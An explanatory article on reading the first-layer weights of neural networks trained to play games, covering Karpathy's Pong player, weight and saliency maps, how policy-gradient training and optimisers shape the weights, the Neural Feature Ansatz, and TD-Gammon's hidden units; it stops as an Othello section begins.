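# Reading the first-layer weights of neural networks trained to play games

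## How a table of weights becomes a picture of the game

A neural network performs a series of simple calculations using many adjustable numbers, called weights. When a network plays a video game or a board game, its input numbers represent the screen or board, cell by cell, and its output numbers represent a move. Hidden units lie between the input and the output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The weights in this first round of multiplication are called first-layer weights, or input weights. Every pair of an input cell and a hidden unit has its own weight, so a researcher can make a picture by taking all the weights that enter one hidden unit and placing each at its cell's position on the screen or board. Since the backgammon programs of the 1990s, people have searched such pictures for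 signs of what the networks learned in training.

Without that arrangement, weights are close to unreadable. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, an article on AI systems that read the weights of other networks, says that a lay reader can make little of a string of values like -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191, and that even a specialist would struggle to work out from them what a model was trained to do. The same numbers may form a line or a patch that a reader can see at once when each is placed at the screen position it applies to.

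### A Pong player with 6,400 inputs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used a small network that plays Pong to explain how machines learn games from the screen alone. Pong is a 1972 table tennis video game in which two paddles move up and down at the left and right edges of the screen and hit a ball back and forth. A player scores a point when the opponent misses the ball, and the first to 21 points wins. The network controls the right paddle, and a simple program built into the game controls the left.

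The Atari version of Pong produces frames of 210 rows by 160 columns with three colour values for each pixel, or 100,800 numbers in all. Karpathy's code keeps only rows 35 to 194, which leaves a square of 160 by 160 pixels. It then takes every second row and column, and only the first of the three colour values, which leaves a grid of 80 by 80 numbers. Finally, it sets the two background values, 144 and 109, to 0 and any remaining non-zero values (the ball and the paddles) to 1.

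A single frame of this kind shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The code therefore subtracts the previous frame from the current one and gives the network the result, a difference frame. A cell of the difference frame holds +1 if an object has just moved onto it, -1 if an object has just left it, and 0 if nothing changed. A paddle that stands still does not appear in the input.

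Strung out into a single column, the difference frame is a vector $x$ of 6,400 numbers. The network has 200 hidden units and one output, and two formulas describe it completely:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad p = \sigma(w_2 \cdot h).$$

$W_1$ is a table of 200 rows and 6,400 columns that holds the 1,280,000 first-layer weights. ReLU is the function that passes positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For hidden unit $k$ the left-hand formula therefore amounts to

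$$h_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_i W_{ki}\, x_i\Big),$$

where $W_{ki}$ is the weight from input cell $i$ to unit $k$. The vector $w_2$ holds 200 outgoing weights, one for each hidden unit, and these decide what a unit's activity does to the move. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $p$ is the probability that the paddle goes up. Otherwise it goes down.

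Many networks also give each unit a bias, a constant that the unit adds to its sum. Karpathy left biases out, so when nothing on the screen has moved, every $h_k$ is zero, $p$ is exactly one half, and the player chooses between its two moves with equal probability. The omission also makes the first layer easier to inspect. A bias shifts the point at which a unit becomes active, but it would not appear in a picture of the unit's weights. Without biases, the pictures of the 200 rows show the entire first layer.

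At the start all the weights are random and the paddle twitches on the spot. Training uses policy gradient, a learning rule that makes actions followed by better-than-usual reward more probable. At every frame the code draws "up" or "down" at random according to $p$, and calculates which small change to each weight would have made the drawn action more likely. The reward comes only when somebody scores, and is +1 for a point won and -1 for a point lost. The code credits that reward to all the actions of the rally before it, with a discount of 1% for each frame further back, so an action 20 frames before a won point receives about 0.82. It then subtracts the average credit over the whole match and divides by the standard deviation, so some actions have positive credit and others negative. The code multiplies each action's proposed weight changes by its credit, adds them to a running total,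 and uses the total to update the weights after every ten matches. A good return in a rally that the player later lost is penalized along with the mistake that lost it, and such errors average out only over very many rallies. After about 8,000 matches, which took three nights on a laptop, the player was slightly better than the built-in opponent.

### From one row to an 80×80 image

Row $k$ of $W_1$ holds the 6,400 weights that enter hidden unit $k$. Before anyone can look at them as a picture, the step that strung the frame out into a vector has to run backwards. Karpathy's code strings the frame out with a function of the Python library NumPy which by default reads a grid row by row, like a page of English. Counting from zero, the cell in row $r$ and column $c$ lands at position

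$$i = 80r + c.$$

In the other direction, $r$ is the whole part of $i/80$ and $c$ is the remainder, so weight number 3,245 belongs at row 40, column 45 of the small frame. Undoing the cropping and the skipping of pixels gives row 115, column 90 of the original Atari screen. Putting all 6,400 weights back in their places and shading or colouring each by its value turns that row of the table into a unit weight image, which shows all the weights entering one hidden unit in the shape of the screen.

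Karpathy published 40 of his 200 unit weight images. In *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning*, Phon-Amnuaisuk (2018) made the same kind of image from a network with 6,400 inputs, 200 hidden units and three outputs (up, down and still). He showed images from before and after training side by side. Both researchers found streaks that look like paths of the ball.

The weights have to be placed in the right order. Filling the 80×80 square column by column instead of row by row flips the image about its diagonal, so a vertical streak becomes horizontal. Because the frame is square, the flipped image shows no sign of the mistake. A wrong width is easier to spot. In a grid 100 cells wide and 64 high, which also holds exactly 6,400 weights, a vertical line breaks up into five dotted columns.

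The order of the inputs matters only to the viewer, because the network can add the terms of the sum $\sum_i W_{ki} x_i$ in any order. If Karpathy had shuffled the 6,400 inputs once before training and kept that order throughout, the player would have had the same chance of learning the game, but its weights, laid out in a square, would have looked like static until someone reversed the shuffle. The network's design doesn't specify that inputs 3,245 and 3,246 are neighbours, so the person who draws the picture has to supply that information.

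### Shades of grey, and a 3×3 example

Weights can be positive or negative, so the natural scale for them has zero in the middle. A common recipe takes $m$, the largest absolute value among the weights on display, and gives a weight $w$ the brightness

$$b = 50\% + 50\% \cdot \frac{w}{m}.$$

A weight of zero appears as medium grey, a weight of $m$ as white and a weight of $-m$ as black. Karpathy's images also use white for positive and black for negative. By default, plotting software often stretches the scale from the smallest weight to the largest instead. If a unit's weights run from -0.2 to 0.6, zero then sits a quarter of the way up the scale, and a cell with no influence looks dark, as though its weight were negative.

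The value of $m$ can be the maximum within one image or the maximum over all 200. A separate $m$ for each image makes patterns in weak units visible, but weak and strong units then look equally vivid. Karpathy's code draws the starting weights at random with a standard deviation of 1/80 (0.0125), and with its own $m$, even a unit that training never changed fills its square with black and white speckle. A common $m$ makes the images comparable, but one extreme weight can push everything else towards grey. The usual fix is to set $m$ a little below the maximum and let the few weights beyond it saturate.

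A screen of nine cells is enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose that a network has two hidden units, A and B, and that the row of $W_1$ for unit A reads

$$(0.0,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.2,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.0,\ -0.4,\ 0.2).$$

Taking these weights three at a time gives the grid on the left below. The grid on the right shows unit B, treated the same way.

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0 & -0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & -0.2 & 0.4 \\ 0.0 & -0.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.0 & -0.3 \\ 0.0 & 0.0 & 0.3 \\ -0.1 & 0.3 & 0.0 \end{pmatrix}$$

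With $m = 0.4$, the brightness values for A are 50, 25 and 100% in the top row, 75, 25 and 100% in the middle row, and 50, 0 and 75% in the bottom row, so the image has a bright bar down its right side. The bar would be along the bottom edge if the same nine numbers were filled in column by column. The strongest weights in B have a size of 0.3, so they are fully white or black if B has its own scale, and somewhat muted if it shares A's.

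Unit A, which has the solid bar, outputs zero when the ball moves along the right-hand column, so it is not simply a detector for a ball in that column. Suppose the ball moves from the top cell of the column to the middle one. The difference frame then has -1 at the top right, +1 at the middle right and zeros elsewhere. Unit A's sum is -0.4 + 0.4 = 0. Unit B's sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because the black cell at the top right is a negative weight, which makes a positive contribution when multiplied by the -1 where the ball left. If the ball moves up instead, B's sum is -0.6, which ReLU turns into zero. Unit B therefore responds when the ball moves down between these two cells but not when it moves up.

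Phon-Amnuaisuk gives the usual explanation of a weight picture, which is that the brighter a pixel is, the more it contributes to the hidden unit's activation when the corresponding input is active. This is true when the input is +1. But his inputs were differences between frames, so the input is −1 at a cell that an object has just left. There, a weight shown as a bright pixel lowers the sum by as much as it would raise it when the object arrives.

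### One map for all the hidden units

Two hundred images are a lot to look at. A weight-norm map condenses them into one, in which each cell shows the combined size of all the weights that leave it:

$$n_i = \sqrt{\sum_k W_{ki}^2}.$$

A unit weight image is a row of $W_1$ folded into the shape of the screen. The norm map goes through the table the other way, takes the length of each column, and folds those 6,400 lengths into the same shape. For the two units above it comes to

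$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Squaring the weights stops positive and negative values from cancelling. In the top-right cell, A has a weight of 0.4 and B has -0.3. A plain sum would give 0.1 and make the cell look unimportant, whereas the norm is 0.5. Because the norm is never negative, the colour scale for this map starts at zero and has no meaningful midpoint.

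The map shows where on the screen the first layer has large weights, which is enough for some purposes, but it omits their signs. The top-right and bottom-middle cells have the same value in the map, even though their weights have opposite signs in both units. The black-over-white pair that made B sensitive to direction becomes two equal cells. The map also doesn't show whether a value comes from one unit or many, since a single weight of 0.5 produces the same norm as 25 weights of 0.1. And the formula leaves out the outgoing weights, so a unit with no effect on the move counts as much as one that dominates it.

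The map should also be compared with its untrained version. In Karpathy's untrained player, each column holds 200 random weights with a standard deviation of 1/80, so its length is close to $\sqrt{200}/80 \approx 0.177$. The untrained map is a nearly even grey, varying by around 5% from cell to cell. A value of 0.18 after training therefore does not show that the cell matters.

Many game-playing networks take in more than one grid at a time. keras-gym, a software library for training such networks, can stack several successive frames into one observation, four by default. Board-game networks often have one grid for the player's own pieces and another for the opponent's. Each grid is an input channel. With four frames of 80×80 cells, the input has 25,600 numbers, so each hidden unit has 25,600 weights, which form four images. Applying the formula above to each channel separately also gives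 four weight-norm maps. Adding the squares across channels as well would give a single map, but it would not show whether a large value comes from weights on the newest frame or the oldest, or on the player's own pieces or the opponent's.

The order of flattening is easier to get wrong when the input has channels. If the frame number $f$ is the last axis of the stack, the four values for one cell are adjacent in the vector, at positions $4(80r + c) + f$. Cutting the row of weights into four consecutive blocks of 6,400 then mixes all four frames in every block.

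Since $W_1(x_t - x_{t-1}) = W_1 x_t - W_1 x_{t-1}$, Karpathy's player, which takes a difference frame as input, computes the same thing as a network that takes both frames as separate channels, with the previous frame's weights fixed at the negative of the current frame's. Drawing the weights for both channels would therefore add no information. If the two channels' weights are learned independently, the network can also respond to a paddle that is standing still.

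### Why the first layer and not the later ones

The first layer is easy to picture because each input has a position on the screen and a meaning before training begins. For example, cell 3,245 is a particular spot on the screen, and a value of +1 means that something has arrived there. Training can change how a hidden unit uses that input, but not what the input means.

In deeper layers, the weights no longer correspond to positions in the game. One of the Pong networks that Phon-Amnuaisuk trained has two hidden layers, of 1,600 and 256 units. Each of the 256 units has 1,600 incoming weights, which could be drawn as a 40-by-40 square, but the square would be meaningless as a picture because the order of the 1,600 units is arbitrary, set by the random start. If two of them were swapped, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network would compute exactly what it did before,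 but the square would look different. To interpret one cell of the square, a reader would first have to know what the corresponding unit in the layer below responds to.

Adding up the first-layer images, each multiplied by its weight into a deeper unit, gives a screen-shaped picture for that unit. But this sum treats every first-layer unit as always active, while ReLU sets some of them to zero at any given moment, so the picture doesn't exactly match what the network computes.

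Even first-layer weights can't always be drawn as a picture of the whole screen. A convolutional network applies the same small block of weights, called a convolutional filter, at every position, so only that block can be drawn. The first layer of Phon-Amnuaisuk's convolutional player has 16 filters of 8×8 cells. These can show an edge or a spot, but not where on the screen it matters.

### Weights, activations and saliency maps

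Once a network is trained, its weights stay fixed, while its activations, the values $h_k$, change with every frame. Published figures sometimes show both as small grey rectangles, but the cells represent different things. After training, Phon-Amnuaisuk froze the weights, ran the game for 50,000 steps and recorded the hidden activations together with the chosen actions. He drew the 200 activations as a 20 by 10 rectangle in which each cell is a hidden unit, and the position of a cell reflects only how the units are numbered. In his 80×80 images of weights, each cell corresponds to a place on the screen.

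A saliency map is easier to confuse with a weight picture, because it does have the shape of the screen. It shows how much each input pixel affects the output in one particular game state. A common way to compute it is to ask how fast the output changes when one nudges a single input. For a network like Karpathy's, with $z = w_2 \cdot h$ as the number that goes into $\sigma$, the answer for cell $i$ is

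$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{k:\, h_k > 0} w_{2,k}\, W_{ki},$$

and the map usually shows its absolute value. (Using $p$ instead of $z$ multiplies every cell by the same factor.) The saliency map is therefore a mixture of unit weight images, with the outgoing weights as proportions, but only the units active in that state take part.

The nine-cell screen shows this dependence when unit A has an outgoing weight of 1 and unit B has one of -1. When the ball moves down the right-hand column, only B is active, $p$ is about 0.35, and the saliency map is the absolute value of B's image, which has 0.3 at both the top right and the middle right. When the ball moves from the centre to the middle right, A's sum is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. Both units are active, $p$ is about 0.57, and the map is the absolute value of A - B, which has 0.7 at the top right and 0.1 at the middle right. The weights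 are the same for both maps. Drawing a unit weight image requires only the stored weights and the order of the inputs, but drawing a saliency map also requires choosing a moment of the game.

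## What the learning rule writes into the input weights

An image of a unit's weights starts as random noise, and the learning rule makes every later change to it. In a network as small as Karpathy's Pong player, that rule reduces to a short formula, so we can predict a good deal about the image before plotting it.

### The gradient for one weight

For each weight, training calculates a gradient, the rate at which some quantity grows when the weight increases slightly. In policy gradient, this quantity is the logarithm of the probability of the move the player made, multiplied by the credit $A$ later assigned to that move. The simplest version, which *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) analyses, multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, and adds the result to the weight.

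Let $a$ be 1 if the player moved up and 0 if it moved down. A small increase in $z$, the number that goes into $\sigma$, changes the log-probability of the chosen move at the rate $a - p$. If "up" had a probability of 0.7 and the player went up, this rate is 0.3; if it went down, -0.7. Multiplying by the credit gives the output error, $A(a-p)$. Hidden unit $k$ reaches the output through its outgoing weight $w_{2,k}$, so its share of the error is $A(a-p)\,w_{2,k}$. ReLU passes that share back if the unit is active and blocks it if the unit is off. Lastly, raising $W_{ki}$ by a small amount raises the unit's sum by $x_i$ times that amount. The gradient for the weight from cell $i$ to unit $k$ is therefore

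$$g_{ki} = \delta_k\, x_i, \qquad \delta_k = \begin{cases} A\,(a-p)\,w_{2,k} & \text{if } h_k > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reward, the move and the rest of the network enter only through $\delta_k$, which is the same for all 6,400 weights of the unit. Only $x_i$ differs from cell to cell. So a single frame changes a unit's image by adding a faint copy of the difference frame, or a faint negative of it, and adds nothing if the unit was off. Over a whole training run with plain gradient steps, the row of weights for unit $k$ becomes

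$$W_k = W_k^{\text{start}} + \eta \sum_t \delta_{k,t}\, x_t,$$

which is the random start plus a weighted sum of the screens on which the unit was active.

The formula does not link a cell to its neighbours. Any streaks or patches come from the objects on the screen, because cells that always hold the same value receive the same changes. Difference frames complicate this for large objects. When a solid paddle eight cells tall moves down by two, the two cells it leaves at the top hold -1, the two it enters at the bottom hold +1, and the six in between hold 0, so the paddle leaves marks only at its ends.

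### Where objects went and what mattered

If a cell is zero on every frame, the gradient for its weights is always zero, so they keep their random initial values. In Karpathy's player, such a cell would keep its speckle throughout training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, give this as the reason maps of their game networks are close to a record of where objects appeared.

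They come close, but the size of $\delta_k$ matters too. On a given screen the player goes up with probability $p$, and the error is then $1-p$ times the credit; otherwise it is $-p$ times the credit. If $A_{\text{up}}$ and $A_{\text{down}}$ are the average credits that follow the two moves, the average output error is

$$p(1-p)\,(A_{\text{up}} - A_{\text{down}}).$$

The bracket measures how much the choice of move matters on that screen. It is zero once the ball has passed the paddle, so those frames don't push the weights in any consistent direction. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how uncertain the choice of move is. It falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a screen barely changes the weights once the player has learned to make the same move on it almost every time.

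An average push of zero still leaves a mark, because each frame brings a push of one sign or the other and these don't cancel exactly. After $n$ pushes of equal size and random sign, a weight has typically moved $\sqrt{n}$ push-lengths from its start. If all $n$ have the same sign, it has moved $n$. A cell that the ball crosses 10,000 times when the move makes no difference can therefore end up as bright as one that it crosses 100 times when the same move is always right. A reader of the finished picture can't separate the two. (The player's own improvement also changes which screens it sees, so the sum mixes frames from bad play and good.)

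### A ball on a four-cell strip

The following case is an illustration worked out from the formula, not a published experiment. A ball crosses a strip of four cells from left to right, one cell per frame, which gives three difference frames:

$$(-1, 1, 0, 0), \qquad (0, -1, 1, 0), \qquad (0, 0, -1, 1).$$

The network has one hidden unit with an outgoing weight fixed at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The player happens to go up on every frame and earns a credit of 1 each time. After each complete crossing, the weights change by the sum of the three frames' contributions. Networks P and Q differ only in their random starting weights.

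| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P at the start | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| P after one update | -0.040 | 0.070 | -0.050 | 0.060 |
| P after two updates | -0.087 | 0.117 | -0.097 | 0.107 |
| Q at the start | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| Q after one update | -0.050 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Q after two updates | -0.098 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.128 |

In P, the unit's sums on the three frames are at first 0.01, -0.02 and 0.01, so the unit is on, off and on. Each active frame contributes $0.1 \times (1 - 0.5025)$, or about 0.05, with a minus sign where the ball left and a plus sign where it arrived. This produces a row of weights with alternating signs. On the next crossing the sums are about 0.11, -0.12 and 0.11, so the unit is active on the same two frames and the weights grow in magnitude with the same signs.

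In Q, all three sums start at 0.01 and all three frames count. Cells 2 and 3 each gain 0.05 when the ball arrives and lose 0.05 when it moves on, so only the cells at the ends of the path have a net change.

The +1 and -1 of the difference frame aren't enough to put opposite signs on neighbouring cells along a path. Each frame pushes its own two cells in opposite directions, but the contributions from successive frames cancel unless $\delta_k$ varies from one frame to the next. ReLU can cause that variation. In P, it switches the unit off on the middle frame, and the first update then makes the pattern self-sustaining. A change of move or of credit along the path could also make $\delta_k$ vary. If the input were the plain frame, with 1 at the ball's position, every active frame would only add to a cell, and the same training would leave a streak of one sign.

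Any stripes should also be spaced more widely for fast balls than for slow ones, because a ball that moves two cells per frame puts the -1 and the +1 two cells apart.

### Weight decay, RMSProp and Adam

Many training programs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016) does this in its policy-gradient update by subtracting a multiple of each parameter from its estimated reward gradient. Ignoring momentum, each update multiplies a weight whose gradient is always zero by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay strength. If this factor is 0.999, then 800 updates, about as many as Karpathy's player went through, leave 45% of the starting noise, and 5,000 leave 0.7%, so the unused parts of the picture fade to grey. Karpathy trained without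 decay, but expected it to have this kind of effect on his images.

Decay also shrinks what the network has learned. The contribution of an old screen fades at the same rate as the starting noise, so the sum favours recent screens, and a weight stays large only if new gradients keep renewing it. Training can come to rest only when the two effects balance. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, work out what the weights must then satisfy. Applied to a single input cell, their result gives the square of its value in the weight-norm map:

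$$n_i^2 = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Big\langle x_i\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \Big\rangle,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss (the error measure that training reduces) and the angle brackets stand for the average over the training examples. The starting weights have dropped out altogether, and a cell that is always zero has a norm of exactly zero. The relation holds only at the end, though. In networks that Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the two sides had a low correlation for most of training and then rose sharply to near-perfect agreement. A game player that someone stops while it is still improving need not satisfy it.

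The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, has a less visible effect. Karpathy used RMSProp, which keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared gradient and divides by its square root:

$$v \leftarrow \rho v + (1-\rho)\, g^2, \qquad W \leftarrow W + \eta\, \frac{g}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If a weight receives the same gradient at every update, $\sqrt{v}$ settles at the size of that gradient and the weight moves by about $\eta$ each time, whether the gradient is 1 or 0.001. The weights for cells with weak but steady signals therefore catch up with the weights for cells with strong signals.

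Rare events gain even more. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.99 and a cell has been silent for so long that $v$ is practically zero. A single gradient $g$ then makes $v$ equal to $0.01g^2$, and the weight jumps by $10\eta$, however small $g$ was. One stray appearance of the ball therefore moves the weight as far as ten updates would at a cell the ball crosses regularly. Adam, a related optimiser, also averages the gradient itself over recent updates. With its usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, a lone gradient after a long silence moves the weight by about $32\eta$ in total, spread over the updates that follow.

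With either optimiser, a cell that never receives a gradient still keeps its starting weights, because dividing a zero gradient leaves it at zero. The border between used and unused cells therefore remains, but brightness among the used cells no longer measures the size of the signals they received. The row is also no longer a plain sum of screens, because the optimiser rescales each cell separately.

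The size of the distortion depends on $\varepsilon$. When gradients are much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the step becomes $\eta g/\varepsilon$, which is again proportional to the gradient. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the Adam settings of two well-known learning programs. Rainbow, which plays Atari games, uses an $\varepsilon$ of $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$, while TD3, which controls simulated robots, uses $10^{-8}$. A cell with steady gradients of a millionth would stay faint under Rainbow's setting but receive nearly full-sized steps under TD3's.

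Adam can also change what weight decay does. If the programmer adds the decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales it, an unused weight's gradient is just that tiny term, which Adam enlarges to a full step towards zero. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and a small enough $\varepsilon$, a weight that starts at 0.0125 shrinks to about zero after roughly 125 updates, almost regardless of $\lambda$. If the program applies the decay separately, the weight still shrinks slowly.

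### Weight pictures and averaged saliency maps

The sum of screens explains where a picture comes from, but not whether its large weights mark the inputs on which the trained network's output depends. The best-known attempt at a general answer is a conjecture in *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, Science, 2024). Later papers call it the Neural Feature Ansatz. An ansatz is an assumed form that researchers propose and then check. The conjecture links two square tables, each with a row and a column for every input cell.

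One of them is $W_1^\top W_1$, whose entry for cells $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k W_{ki} W_{kj}$. Its diagonal is the weight-norm map with every value squared. The other entries contain some of the information that the norm map omits. In the nine-cell example, the entry for the top-right and bottom-middle cells is -0.25, the lowest value that their norms allow, which shows that the two cells' weights have opposite signs. The norm map doesn't include these signs.

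The other table is the average gradient outer product. For every training input $x$, one takes the gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which is the saliency map with its signs left in, multiplies each of its entries by each other entry, and averages the results:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_t)\, \nabla f(x_t)^\top.$$

The diagonal of $G$ is the average of the squared saliency maps. According to the conjecture, after training

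$$W_1^\top W_1 \propto G^{\alpha}$$

for some positive power $\alpha$. If this holds, the first layer's weights alone reveal how sensitive the output is to each cell, averaged over the inputs the network trained on.

The gradient formula shows why one might expect this. Suppose the first layer starts at zero and trains on a single example $x$. Each update adds a multiple of $x$ to every row of $W_1$, so $W_1^\top W_1$ ends up as a multiple of $xx^\top$. The output depends on the input only through $W_1$, so its gradient is also a multiple of $x$, and the tables match. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) prove this case in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, an early version of the work, and note that a non-zero start adds a term that prevents an exact match. The argument fails with many examples, because $\delta_k$ no longer has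 the same pattern across units for every example.

For a network built like the Pong player, with $f = z$, the second table works out as $G = W_1^\top M W_1$, where

$$M_{kl} = w_{2,k}\, w_{2,l} \times (\text{share of screens on which units } k \text{ and } l \text{ are both active}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the match is exact if $M$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, if all units have equal influence and no two are ever active together. Real networks don't meet these conditions. But under small plain gradient steps, the squared length of a unit's row of weights and the square of its outgoing weight change by the same amount. So a unit whose image grows stronger also gains influence on the move, which pushes the norm map toward a match. With RMSProp or Adam, the two changes are no longer exactly equal.

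Most of the published evidence comes from classifiers. In the 2022 version, Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two tables. On four tasks with photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile, the first-layer correlations were between 0.970 and 0.998. The match also appeared with Adam and with nonlinear functions other than ReLU. The later article, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, also reports evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. In the tabular tests, however, the first layer started close to zero, and the researchers subtracted the starting weights before comparing, which removed the noise that fills the unused cells of an ordinary weight picture.

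Some of their face and object experiments show that, in a classifier whose pixels are always active, the diagonal of $W_1^\top W_1$ can separate what the network uses from what is merely present. They joined each of 50,000 small photographs to a handwritten digit, so that either half could have given the answer. The large diagonal entries were mainly on the digit, although the photograph filled its half of every input. A network that judged whether a person wore lipstick had its large weights around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's lips lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22. A diagonal with no visible pattern is weaker evidence, because a network can fit its training data without changing its first layer. When they froze the random first layer of a network that learned to detect glasses, it fitted its training photographs as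 well as a fully trained one did, though it made far more errors on new ones.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that in a network of $L$ layers without nonlinear functions, the power $\alpha$ is exactly $1/L$ throughout training if the layers start in balance with each other. If they start out of balance, weight decay removes the discrepancy exponentially fast. A picture of the weights therefore has less contrast in a deeper network. In the simplest case, where the cells don't interact, a cell's norm is proportional to its sensitivity raised to the power $1/L$. A cell that affects the output sixteen times as strongly as another then has four times its norm in a two-layer network and twice its norm in a four-layer one.

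ReLU networks can violate the conjecture. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a network that adds the positive parts of its two inputs, using one hidden unit for each. Its $W_1^\top W_1$ is the identity matrix, but both units are active together on a quarter of the inputs, which gives $G$ off-diagonal entries that raising it to a power cannot remove. Adding a third unit that takes in both inputs and has an outgoing weight of zero makes the match perfect. This unit does not change the output, so agreement between the two matrices is poor evidence about how a network computes. The diagonals agree in both versions of the network, and a norm map shows only the diagonal.

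A more troubling case for reading game networks comes from Boix-Adsera and colleagues, who trained a network with four inputs to learn the function $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$. In all but about one in 100,000 training examples, the first two inputs are 1 and the last two are 0. The average $G$ therefore reflects almost entirely the first two inputs, while the trained weights concentrate on the last two, which are rarely active but have fifty times the effect when they are. The similarity between the two tables was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match. The prediction from their own theorem, which requires weight decay and completed training, scored 0.994 on the same network. Games also have long routine stretches and rare decisive moments, so a bright cell in a norm map could be one that matters little on average.

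Beaglehole et al. (2024) later proved in *Feature Learning as Alignment* that, in particular high-dimensional settings, gradient descent aligns the weights with the gradients early in training. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) and *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) use $G$ as a learning method in its own right. They apply it to mathematical tasks with kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored examples and have no layers of weights to train.

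Nobody appears to have published a test on a reinforcement learning agent. The existing proofs assume a fixed set of examples, but a game-playing agent produces its own, and the result would depend on whether one averaged over the screens from all of training or only those the finished agent meets. For an agent like Karpathy's, the comparison would take little work. One could run some matches, square and average the saliency maps, and compare the result with the squared weight-norm map, computed both with and without subtracting the starting weights.

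## What people saw in the weights of backgammon, Othello and Pong players

### Two units of a backgammon network

Backgammon is a race along a track of 24 locations. Two players roll dice and move fifteen pieces each, called men, in opposite directions, and the first to take all their own men off the far end wins. If an opponent lands on a man that stands alone (a blot), it goes to the bar and has to start again from there. Two or more men on one location form a point, where the opponent can't land.

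*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself. The best version given only the raw position had 40 hidden units. After 200,000 training games, it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which used hand-designed features and learned from recorded expert games. Tesauro found spatially organised patterns of positive and negative values in the weights between the inputs and the hidden units, and these roughly matched features that a programmer might have built in. He took this as a sign that such networks can discover features on their own.

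In 1992 he had published drawings of the weights of two of the 40 units. He had to choose a layout for them because a backgammon position is not a grid of pixels. Each location on the board has four inputs for Black's men (one man, two, three, and any beyond three) and four for White's. Each drawing has one row for each of the 24 locations and one column for each of these eight inputs. An extra row at the top holds the remaining six inputs, which give the men on the bar, the men already off the board and whose turn it is. Each weight is a square, white if positive and black if negative, and its size shows the weight's magnitude.

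In the first unit, the weights for Black's blots and points are negative and grow steadily in size from location 1 to location 24. Black's men move towards location 1, so a man on location $L$ has $L$ steps to go. If each man contributes $-cL$ to the unit's sum, the men together contribute $-c$ times the total distance Black has left. For example, two men on locations 20 and 5 contribute $-25c$, which rises to $-19c$ when the first moves six steps. The unit also has a positive weight for Black men off the board and a negative one for White men off the board. Tesauro read the unit as an estimate of Black's winning chances based on Black's lead in the race.

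The second unit has strong positive weights for Black's points in his own home board (the last six locations before his men leave) and for White men on the bar. It has positive weights for White blots and negative ones for White points in Black's home board. An experienced player recognises these as the ingredients of a successful attack, since a White man on the bar can't return through a home board that Black has closed. The drawings also came with the units' effects on the output, which makes the readings much more useful. Both units raise the network's estimate of Black's chances and lower its estimate of White's.

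The style of play fits both pictures. The self-taught networks tended to run with their men, and they were good at exchanges of hits and sudden attacks. But the network was poor at the race, the late stage after the two sides have passed each other, even though the first unit might suggest a strong racer. On 248 racing positions, it matched a human expert's choice about 65% of the time, well below networks trained only on races.

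The likely reason is that nearly every legal way of playing a given roll moves the men the same total distance, so a unit that only adds up distance gives all the candidate moves almost the same sum. Such a unit can help the network judge who is ahead without helping it choose a move. The feature Tesauro described may well be there, but someone who sees it in the picture of the weights could wrongly conclude that the network plays races well. He also claimed only that a knowledgeable player could interpret some of the structure in the weights, and two readable units out of 40 don't show how much of it can be interpreted.

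### Othello, with and without hidden units

Othello players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. No one can trap a disc in a corner. The squares next to a corner are risky, because a disc there may let the opponent take the corner.

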